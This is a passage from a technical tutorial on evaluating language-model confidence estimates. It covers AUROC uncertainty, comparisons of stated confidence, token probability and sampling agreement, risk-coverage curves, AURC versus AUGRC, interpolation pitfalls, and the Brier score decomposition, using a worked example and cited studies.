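*Q*₁ approximates the probability that two random right answers both rank above one random wrong answer. *Q*₂ approximates the probability that one random right answer ranks above two random wrong ones. Both terms are needed because pairs that share an answer are not independent. For example, a single wrong answer with very high confidence ranks above almost every right answer, so almost all the pairs that include it are in the wrong order.

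The table applies the formula to an AUROC of 0.8.

| Right | Wrong | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.055 |
| 1,900 | 10 | 0.052 |

With 200 answers, the standard error is almost twice as large if only ten of them are wrong. Collecting ten times as many right answers then barely helps, because the estimate still depends on where the same ten errors fall in the ranking. The problem grows as models improve. A model that is 98% accurate on a benchmark makes only about ten errors in 500 questions.

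AUROC can vary widely when a model makes few errors, as results on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, show in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. With five samples per problem, gpt-oss-20b's majority answers were 98.2% accurate, or about one error in 60. The AUROC of sampling agreement was 0.820, with a standard deviation of 0.228 across repeated draws of the samples. DeepSeek-R1-8B made about 16 errors on the same problems, and the standard deviation of its AUROC was 0.035.

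For the worked example, the formula gives standard errors of about 0.13 for V and 0.09 for T, but it is only approximate with so few answers and so many ties. If these were real data, the difference of 0.219 between the channels would be weak evidence.

The strength of the evidence for a difference between two AUROCs depends on how the estimates vary together. When two channels score the same answers, their AUROCs can be correlated, because an unusually easy set of questions may raise both. If each has a standard error of 0.055 and the estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.078. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 0.049. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this correlation and can miss a real difference.

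The paired bootstrap takes the correlation into account without a formula:

1. Draw as many questions as the data set has, with replacement, keeping each question's label and both confidence scores together.
2. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn questions and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If that range excludes zero, the data support a difference between the channels. When a question has several answers, they all have to be drawn together because they are not independent. AUROC is undefined for any draw that contains no wrong answers. If this happens often, the data set has too few errors to compare the channels.

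The meaning of a bootstrap interval depends on what is redrawn. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* computes its intervals by redrawing model samples while keeping the questions fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the result would change if the same model answered the same questions again, but not how much it would change with other questions of the same kind.

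### Stated confidence against token probability

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) was an early empirical study of how to get models to state their confidence, and it focused on prompting techniques. Later studies covered more models and compared stated confidence with other measures of confidence. Their results differ on which measure ranks answers best.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. In a single prompt, they asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. Each response had three scores: the stated number, the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole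 response, and a hedging score. For the hedging score, a second language model read the response with the number removed and rated how certain it sounded.

Averaged over the models, the hedging score was best on both ECE and AUROC, by roughly 10% over the next best channel. Results varied a lot between models, as four of them show.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: stated | AUROC: token | AUROC: hedging | ECE: stated | ECE: token | ECE: hedging |
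|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.829 | 0.750 | 0.809 | 0.752 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 0.697 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no reasoning | 0.248 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 |

For GPT-4.1, token confidence has by far the lowest ECE but also the lowest AUROC, so which method is best depends on the metric. For Qwen3-14B in reasoning mode, token confidence has the highest AUROC, although its ECE is slightly worse than the hedging score's. Token confidence had the highest AUROC in five of the eight Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested in reasoning mode. Across all models, ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated for the hedging score. Brom cites a similar divergence within one model. Fadli and colleagues found that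 Jev's calibration error did not grow on Indonesian regional languages, but its ranking of its own errors got worse.

The average advantage of the hedging score is probably overstated. Qwen3-0.6B answers only a quarter of the questions correctly, yet its hedging AUROC is higher than that of the 32-billion-parameter version. Tao and colleagues traced this to responses that ignored the instructions. The judge gave these responses low confidence, and they were usually wrong, so the score detected malformed output rather than the model's uncertainty. An average of 17% of responses were also excluded because a program could not extract an answer or a score from them, and eleven models had no token score.

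Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about token probabilities in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave seven models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. In the preprint, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.52 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.68 for GPT-4o, while the AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.67 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.83 for Llama 3-70B. Token probability had the higher AUROC in all seven models. Further tests on English, Chinese and French questions gave similar results.

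These differences are too large to be noise. With about 313 wrong answers from GPT-4o, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.014, which is consistent with the reported interval of 0.65 to 0.71. Ties may partly explain why stated confidence performs weakly. Typical values ranged from 90 for Llama 3-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and a model that nearly always gives a confidence of 100 produces mostly tied pairs.

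Phi-3-Mini appears in both studies, but a different confidence measure has the higher AUROC in each. On the medical questions, its stated confidence scored 0.52 and its token probability 0.67. On MMLU-Pro, Tao and colleagues measured 0.575 for stated confidence and 0.530 for token probability.

The most likely reason is that the token scores cover different text. Bentegeac and colleagues used the token probability of the response to a multiple-choice question. Tao and colleagues averaged over a response that included an explanation, so most of the token probabilities reflected its wording. Suppose that an explanation has 100 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.9, followed by the option letter. The whole response scores 0.901 if the letter's probability is 1 and 0.895 if it is 0.5. Uncertainty between two options therefore lowers the score by only 0.006, and small differences in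 how predictable the explanations are can easily outweigh that.

Kim and Kang's experiments also showed that the text before an answer can change token AUROC considerably. The two studies differ in their questions and prompts as well, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. That would require computing both token scores on the same responses. Until then, neither result is strong evidence about token probability in general.

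### Sampling agreement and the number of samples

Tao and colleagues also tested sampling agreement on Qwen3 models without reasoning. They kept the original response and drew ten more. The confidence was the share of responses that chose the same option as the original. For Qwen3-32B this gave an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for the best of the three scores that need only one response. Agreement also had the highest AUROC in the other models with at least 8 billion parameters, sometimes by a small margin.

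*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* seems to contradict this. It tested three reasoning models, largely on subjects from the same MMLU-Pro benchmark, and concluded that sampling agreement ranks answers less well than stated confidence. But it compared the two at equal numbers of samples, so when it drew eight responses, it also averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the majority answer. The table shows AUROC averaged over models and tasks. The combined score is the simple average of stated confidence and agreement.

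| Subject area | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Agreement among eight samples loses to stated confidence averaged over eight samples, but beats the confidence stated in one. Tao and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, so much of the conflict comes from how many responses each channel was allowed. (The comparison with one sample is not exact, because with eight samples the scored answer is the majority answer, which is right slightly more often.)

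Reasoning length also seems to matter. When the researchers ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning, with token use matched, agreement between samples was a markedly weaker signal under long reasoning, while stated confidence remained a strong one. This may be because a model that reasons at length has already discarded many of the alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement.

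There are also exceptions to the averages. With eight samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.668 on law questions, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. Agreement also scored higher on the AIME problems, 0.900 to 0.817, but the size of that gap is uncertain because there were few errors.

Ties help explain why the combined score succeeds with just two samples. Two samples either agree or disagree, so agreement has only two values and most pairs are likely to tie. Adding the stated confidence separates many of the tied answers. Channel V, for example, ties on 46 of its 96 pairs. A second signal that resolved all of these ties correctly would raise its AUROC from 0.604 to 0.844, while one that resolved them at random would leave it at 0.604 on average. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation, since agreement and stated confidence were least correlated when there were few samples,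 which is also when combining them helped most.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found that agreement did well, but they tested calibration error. They drew 20 responses per question from five open-weight models on three data sets, grouped the responses by meaning, and derived three signals: how confident the wording sounded, the token probabilities, and agreement, measured as the share of responses in the largest group. They recalibrated each signal on 30% of the questions and rewrote the answers so that their wording matched the new confidence. Agreement reduced the wording's calibration error most on all three data sets, by 45% to 59%, compared with 42% to 51% for token probability and 38% to 43% for the original wording.

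Those results concern calibration, as does most of the method. The recalibration step fits a logistic curve to each signal's average confidence, which leaves AUROC unchanged if the curve rises. The rewriting could still change how confident each answer sounds to readers relative to the others, but it would take a separate test to show whether readers could pick out wrong answers more easily.

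## Drawing the risk–coverage curve for abstention

Channels A and B had the same AUROC, but their errors fell at different points in the ranking. A developer who wants a model to abstain needs to know where the errors fall, because the threshold determines how many questions the model still answers and how many of those answers are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows both numbers for every threshold.

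### From a threshold to a curve

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to decide, and its modern form to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who described it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If the system answers *C* questions correctly and *E* incorrectly out of *N*,

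$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

To draw the curve from a set of graded answers:

1. Sort the answers from the highest confidence to the lowest.
2. Set the threshold at the highest score, so that only answers with that score pass.
3. Record the coverage and the selective risk.
4. Lower the threshold to the next distinct score and record both again, until every answer passes.

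For the 20 answers in the worked example, this gives two points for V and three for T.

| Channel | Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 50% | 30% |
| V | 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| T | 0.99 | 8 | 1 | 40% | 12.5% |
| T | 0.95 | 14 | 3 | 70% | 21.4% |
| T | 0.85 | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% |

On a graph with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis, both curves end at 40% error, because a system that answers every question makes the same eight mistakes whichever channel it uses. At lower coverage T is much better, with a lower error rate at 70% coverage than V has at 50%. If a channel ordered the answers at random, its curve would on average be a flat line at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this baseline for comparison. V is only a little better than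 the baseline, since abstaining on half the questions lowers its error rate from 40% to 30%.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so V's perfect ECE doesn't improve its curve. Recalibrating T's scores without changing their order wouldn't change T's curve either. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, cite a theoretical analysis in which Rabanser and Papernot make the same point about selective prediction.

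### Reading the curve at a required error rate

Developers often start from a limit on the error rate and want to answer as many questions as it allows. To find that number, draw a horizontal line at the limit and take the largest coverage at which the curve is on or below it. With a limit of 25%, T can answer 70% of the questions and V cannot answer any. With a limit of 30%, V can answer 50% and T still 70%. (Which limit makes sense depends on the cost of a wrong answer compared with that of an abstention.)

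We need the *largest* such coverage because a real curve can go up and down. Channel A's most confident answer is wrong and its next 12 are right, so its selective risk is 100% after one answer but 7.7% after 13. With a limit of 10%, A can answer 13 of the 20 questions. Channel B has nine right answers followed by four wrong ones, so it can answer only ten under the same limit. With a limit of 5%, A can answer none and B can answer nine.

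Results on language models can also look very different depending on which point of the curve is reported. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared having a model check its own answer with using the answer's average log-likelihood. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, self-checking raised coverage at 10% error about fiftyfold, from 0.9% to 46.3%, but reduced error at 80% coverage by about a quarter, from 36.9% to 27.1%. Coverage at a strict error limit is sensitive to a few confident mistakes, since a single error among the top nine answers puts the error rate above 10%. On TruthfulQA, self-checking lowered the same model's error at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, but the summed log-likelihood did better still, at 37.5%.

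A model trained to reply "I don't know" has no threshold to adjust, so it has one coverage and one error rate, which give a single point on the graph. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a model with a confidence method by moving the method's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates. If a trained model answered 70% of the 20 questions with an error rate of 25%, T would have a lower error rate, 21.4%, at the same coverage.

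A threshold chosen from the curve may not keep its error rate on new questions. T's 12.5% rests on one error in eight answers, and an exact 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.3% to 53%. Searching many thresholds for one that just meets the limit also favours thresholds whose error rates are low on this data set by chance. The error rate at the chosen threshold needs checking on held-out answers, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does for each of its target rates.

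### AURC, excess AURC and AUARC

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for a finite data set without ties:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Here *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* most confident answers. AURC is the average of this selective risk over every value of *k*, so lower is better.

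Both V and T have ties, so the order within each tied group is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026) therefore uses the expected error rate under a random order of the tied answers. One of the eight answers in T's top group is wrong, so the expected error rate is 12.5% at each of the first eight steps. It then rises to 21.4% at the fourteenth answer and 40% at the twentieth. The average over all 20 steps is 0.206. The same calculation gives 0.333 for V, and would give 0.400 for a random order of all 20 answers.

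AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the quality of the ranking. If all 12 right answers came before all 8 wrong ones, the AURC would still be 0.103, because the system would have to include wrong answers once coverage passed 60%. If the model had only 6 right answers out of 20, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.356, worse than V's. We can therefore use AURC to compare two models' confidence channels only if the models are about equally accurate.

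Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking of the same answers, which gives 0.230 for V and 0.102 for T. When two channels score the same answers, the subtraction lowers both by the same amount, so their order stays the same. When different models are compared, it removes only part of the effect of accuracy. With many answers, a random ranking has an excess AURC of −acc · ln(acc), where acc is the model's accuracy. This is 0.306 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.095 for one that is right 90% of the time, although neither ranking contains any information about which answers are right.

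The accuracy–rejection curve plots the same information with the share of questions rejected on the horizontal axis and the accuracy on the remaining questions on the vertical axis. A higher area under this curve (AUARC) is better. If both areas use the same rule for ties and end points, AUARC = 1 − AURC, which gives 0.667 for V and 0.794 for T.

### AUGRC and its link to AUROC

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the area under a different curve, which plots generalized risk instead of selective risk. Generalized risk is the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly at a given threshold, and it equals selective risk times coverage. When T answers 40% of the questions with an error rate of 12.5%, its generalized risk is 5%. At its next two points, T's generalized risk is 15%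 and 40%. V's is 15% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage.

The area under this curve is the AUGRC. If the curve starts at zero and straight lines join the points, the area for V is

$$0.5 \times \frac{0+0.15}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.15+0.40}{2} = 0.175$$

and for T it is

$$0.4 \times \frac{0+0.05}{2} + 0.3 \times \frac{0.05+0.15}{2} + 0.3 \times \frac{0.15+0.40}{2} = 0.1225.$$

Averaged over all levels of coverage, 17.5% of all questions would get a wrong answer with V and 12.25% with T.

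We can derive the exact relation between AUGRC and AUROC by counting. Suppose first that there are no ties. As the threshold falls, each wrong answer raises the curve by 1/*N* when it enters, and the curve keeps that extra height until full coverage. Each wrong answer therefore adds a strip of height 1/*N* to the area. The strip's width is the share of answers ranked below the wrong answer, plus half a step because the curve slopes upwards while the answer enters.

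The answers ranked below a wrong answer are either right or wrong. Over the whole data set:

- The number of pairs with a wrong answer above a right one is (1 − AUROC) · *n*ᴿ*n*ᵂ, by the definition of AUROC.
- The number of pairs of two wrong answers is *n*ᵂ(*n*ᵂ − 1)/2, since one of the two is always above the other. The half-steps add another *n*ᵂ/2, for a total of *n*ᵂ²/2.

Each unit in these counts has an area of 1/*N*². Dividing by *N*² and writing acc for *n*ᴿ/*N* gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive with integrals:

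$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot \mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

Ties do not change the result, because a straight line across a tied group counts each tied pair of a right and a wrong answer as one half, as AUROC does. With an accuracy of 0.6, the formula gives 0.396 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.175 for V and 0.177 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.1225 for T, which match the areas above.

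The second term, 0.08, is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. A random ranking has (1 − acc)/2, or 0.2. We can also read AUGRC as a probability. If we draw two answers at random, it is the probability that the first is wrong and has the higher confidence, with ties counting one half. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both answers are wrong, or that one is wrong and ranks above the right one. That probability is actually twice the AUGRC.)

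If two channels score the same answers, they have the same accuracy, so the channel with the higher AUROC must have the lower AUGRC. T's better results on both metrics therefore count as one piece of evidence. AUGRC adds information when the answers differ, for instance when one method picks the majority answer from several samples and so changes the accuracy. Suppose such a method is right 70% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.75. Its AUGRC is 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.0975, which is better than T's despite the lower AUROC, because fewer of its answers are wrong.

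### How much a confident error should count

AURC and AUROC can rank channels differently, even on the same answers. Channels A and B both have an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUGRC of 0.110, but A's AURC is 0.258 and B's is 0.152. If B also ranked a fifth wrong answer above its last three right ones, its AUROC would fall to 0.844, below A's, but its AURC would be 0.162, still far better than A's.

The cause is A's single error at the top, which makes the selective risk 100% after one answer, 50% after two and 33% after three. All of these values enter the average. The table shows how much one wrong answer adds to each area when there are 20 answers.

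| Rank of the wrong answer | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| 15 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

Moving an error from first to second place improves AURC by 0.05, but moving it from tenth to eleventh improves it by only 0.005. Either move improves AUGRC by 0.0025. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is, in general, an error rate that weights each answer by −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher. The weights average 1 and have no upper limit. The median answer has a weight of 0.69, and an answer at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6.

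Traub and colleagues consider this weighting a flaw. They argue that a summary metric should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, and AURC does not meet this requirement. In one of their examples, with 20 predictions, a score with lower accuracy and lower AUROC than another gets the better AURC because the other score has one very confident error.

They found the same problem on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One confidence method had better accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Four of the first method's 446 errors, made with very high confidence, produced the first four peaks in its curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The researchers looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found that the images were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may amplify labelling mistakes.

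Graders of language-model answers also make such mistakes, for example by rejecting correct answers because of their formatting. If a grader wrongly rejected channel B's most confident answer, B's AURC would more than double, from 0.152 to 0.332, while its AUGRC would rise from 0.110 to 0.159. An evaluator who uses AURC should therefore check by hand the most confident answers that were marked wrong. This takes little time because only the first few have much effect on AURC.

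In a comparison of 13 confidence methods on six image data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six. The choice of metric can therefore matter in practice, but it may not always matter much. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, nine of the 13 methods had AUGRCs between 0.00338 and 0.00347, so a change of order among them may have little practical effect. Some of the methods also alter the classifier, so the comparison mixes differences in accuracy with differences in how well the methods rank predictions.

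Two years earlier, some of the same authors had recommended AURC in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) because they wanted a measure that covers both accuracy and ranking. With AUROC alone, a method can score well by making the classifier worse, as long as the extra errors are easy to detect. This is still a good reason not to rely on AUROC when methods change the answers, but AUGRC also covers both accuracy and ranking.

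A better argument for AURC is that users experience selective risk. Someone who receives an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the questions on which the system abstained don't affect that. A generalized risk of 5% means a 12.5% error rate among the answers given at 40% coverage, but only 5.6% at 90%. When a cautious system answers few questions, users see only the top of the ranking. For such a system B is better than A, and neither AUROC nor AUGRC reflects the difference.

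But AURC doesn't represent that system well either, because it averages over every level of coverage. With an error limit of 10%, A can answer 13 questions and B only 10, yet B's AURC is much better. If the developer knows roughly what share of questions the system should answer, it is better to compare selective risk over that range. Traub and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a partial AUGRC that leaves out irrelevant levels of coverage. If the range is unknown and the channels score the same answers, AUROC is enough to rank them, and the curves show whether one is better at every level of coverage or they cross.

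### Ties and interpolation

V has only two distinct scores, so its curve has only two points. Software has to interpolate between them, and the method it uses can change which channel ranks higher.

Real models have this problem too. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label the sentiment of 872 movie-review sentences from the SST-2 data set and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. A developer who required 98% accuracy would therefore have to reject another 16% of the answers.

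Three methods are commonly used to fill the gaps between the curve's points. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy at its previous level until the system has rejected enough answers to reach the next threshold. The random-order rule assumes the system chooses at random among tied answers and uses the expected result.

The rules must also cover the end of the curve, where the system answers nothing and so has no error rate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore leaves selective risk undefined at zero coverage, while accuracy–rejection curves conventionally set accuracy to 1 at that point. This convention makes little difference when a channel has thousands of distinct scores, but when it has only two, a straight line to that point covers a large part of the graph.

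The table shows AUARC for the worked example under each rule, with a third channel that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

| Channel | Linear | Stepwise | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| T | 0.832 | 0.766 | 0.794 |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Under linear interpolation, the constant scores higher than V. The constant has one real point, at 60% accuracy with nothing rejected, and the software draws a line from there to 100% accuracy, although no threshold produces the values along that line. V's extra information lowers its score because it adds a real point, at 70% accuracy with half the answers rejected, that lies below the line.

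Leaving out zero coverage is no safer. If the software computes AURC only between the points it has, a constant confidence score gets an area of zero, which looks like a perfect result.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the interpolation rule also reversed rankings on real data. They compared five methods on four classification data sets, including SST-2. The table shows the methods' averages for Qwen3-32B, along with a baseline of random scores.

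| Method | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 |
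| Random scores | – | 0.652 | 0.482 | 0.223 |

Sampling agreement fell from first to last of the five methods when stepwise interpolation replaced linear interpolation. With four samples, it can take only a few values, and if all four usually agree, it behaves much like the constant in the worked example. The AUARC of random scores is close to the average accuracy, about 0.65. By a rough calculation, a constant would have a linear AUARC of about 0.83 at that accuracy, close to the 0.808 for sampling agreement. So sampling agreement probably ranked first more because of the line drawn to 100% accuracy than because of any ability to find errors. Token probability has almost no ties, and its score did not change.

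In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sampling agreement also fell from first place to last. These tests compared only four methods because token probabilities were not available. Stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few values when either model reasoned before answering.

These results come from only four samples on classification tasks, so they don't overturn the good results for agreement among more samples on harder questions. The methods also used different prompts, and their answers may have differed in accuracy. Such a difference in accuracy may be one reason token probability has a higher stepwise AUARC than plain stated confidence despite its lower AUROC.

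Linear interpolation is easy to use by accident. Merdjanovska and colleagues checked the code of several earlier studies and found that researchers often computed the area with a general-purpose function from the Python library scikit-learn that joins points with straight lines. Recent work on language models still uses this rule for AURC. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses trapezoidal integration, which is the same method. How much this affects a result depends on the number of ties and on how the code treats zero coverage.

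Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation for every channel and consider random tie-breaking too optimistic when there are few distinct scores. The second claim is debatable, because a developer who needs to reject a quarter of the questions could reject a random half of V's lower group and would, on average, get the accuracy that random tie-breaking predicts. Stepwise interpolation describes a system that uses thresholds alone. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator names it and applies it to every channel. Both rules put the constant last in the worked example.

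A channel with more distinct scores avoids much of the problem. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to other digits in each position. Merdjanovska and colleagues used these probabilities to compute an average value for each digit, then added the two results. On SST-2 this raised the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630, and the developer who required 98% accuracy had to reject 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four data sets, the stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

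Ranking the channels in their results by ECE would lead to a very different choice. Random scores have a lower ECE than token probability (0.223 against 0.283), although their AUROC is at chance and using them to reject answers would not improve accuracy. The 0.223 is puzzling, however, because Merdjanovska and colleagues describe the random scores as uniform between 0 and 1, and with ten equal-width bins such scores should have an ECE of at least 0.25, whatever the model's accuracy. They may have used different bins or a different range of scores, so the size of the gap between random scores and token probability is uncertain.

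## Splitting the Brier score to find the resolution term

AUROC and the risk–coverage curve use only the order of the confidence scores, while ECE uses only the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score responds to both, which makes it a tempting way to settle a conflict between the other measures. For *N* answers with confidences *c*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

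A lower Brier score is better. In the worked example, V scores 0.230 and T scores 0.322. T does worse than even a constant confidence of 0.6, which scores 0.240 without separating right answers from wrong ones. Splitting the score into parts shows how T can score so badly while ranking answers well.

### Deriving the three terms

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To derive it, we group the answers that have equal confidence. Suppose *n*ₖ answers have confidence *p*ₖ and a share *a*ₖ of them is right. Each right answer contributes (1 − *p*ₖ)² and each wrong one contributes *p*ₖ², so the group's average is

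$$a_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-a_k)p_k^2 = p_k^2-2p_ka_k+a_k = (p_k-a_k)^2+a_k(1-a_k).$$

The first part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second part stays the same whatever confidence the channel gives the group, and it is largest when half of the group's answers are right.

Now we average over all the groups, weighting each by its share of the answers. The second part equals *a*ₖ − *a*ₖ². The average of *a*ₖ is the base rate *b*, and the average of *a*ₖ² is *b*² plus the variance of the group accuracies. This gives

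$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term is a squared version of ECE, so lower is better. The resolution term measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the base rate, and higher is better because it is subtracted. The uncertainty term is the upper limit on resolution and depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every channel that scores the same answers.

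The table works out the first two terms for the 20 answers.

| Channel | Confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Added to reliability | Added to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.005 |
| V | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.005 |
| T | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| T | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| T | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.056 |

With an uncertainty term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the sums are:

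- V: 0 − 0.010 + 0.24 = 0.230
- T: 0.169 − 0.088 + 0.24 = 0.322 (the last digit reflects rounding)

T has nearly nine times V's resolution but a worse Brier score, because its reliability term is much larger. Most of that term comes from the group with confidence 0.85, in which only one answer in six is right. The same group supplies most of T's resolution, because its accuracy is far from the base rate. The group with confidence 0.95, whose accuracy is close to the base rate, adds almost nothing to resolution.

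### What recalibration would recover

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the same terms can be calculated from three ordinary Brier scores: one for the original confidences, one after replacing each confidence with its group's accuracy, and one for a constant equal to the base rate. For T these are 0.322, 0.152 and 0.240. Reliability is the first minus the second, which is how much recalibration would lower the Brier score. Resolution is the third minus the second, which is how much better the recalibrated channel scores than the constant.

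If T were perfectly recalibrated, it would therefore score 0.152 and beat V by a wide margin. Recalibration would not improve V's score, because its reliability term is already zero. Zhu and Ebert write that, in general, statistical correction can always improve the reliability of weather forecasts but not their resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) adds that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

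Language models can show the same pattern as T. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B answered 26.7% of its attempts at EntityQuestions, a factual data set, correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 but a Brier score of 0.455. A constant of 0.267 would have scored about 0.196, so by the Brier score alone the stated confidence looks worse than useless. The gap of 0.259 is reliability minus resolution, so the reliability term must be at least that large. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads confidence from the model's internal activations. It scored 0.097, which requires a resolution of at least 0.099, or half the uncertainty term. (These figures are approximate for stated confidence, which was missing for about 10% of the answers.)

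Resolution depends on how a channel groups the answers, not on the numbers it assigns to the groups, so it can be used for scores that were never meant as probabilities. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), for example, applies Murphy's split to models' ratings of their own ability and effort on a task, after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling affects the reliability term but not the resolution term, as long as different ratings stay different.

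### How resolution differs from AUROC

Resolution ignores both the values of the scores and their order. Suppose we reverse T's ranking by giving 0.85 to the group that is 87.5% right and 0.99 to the group that is 16.7% right. The groups contain the same answers as before, so resolution is still 0.088. AUROC falls from 0.823 to 0.177, because every pair of answers that T ordered correctly is now in the wrong order and vice versa.

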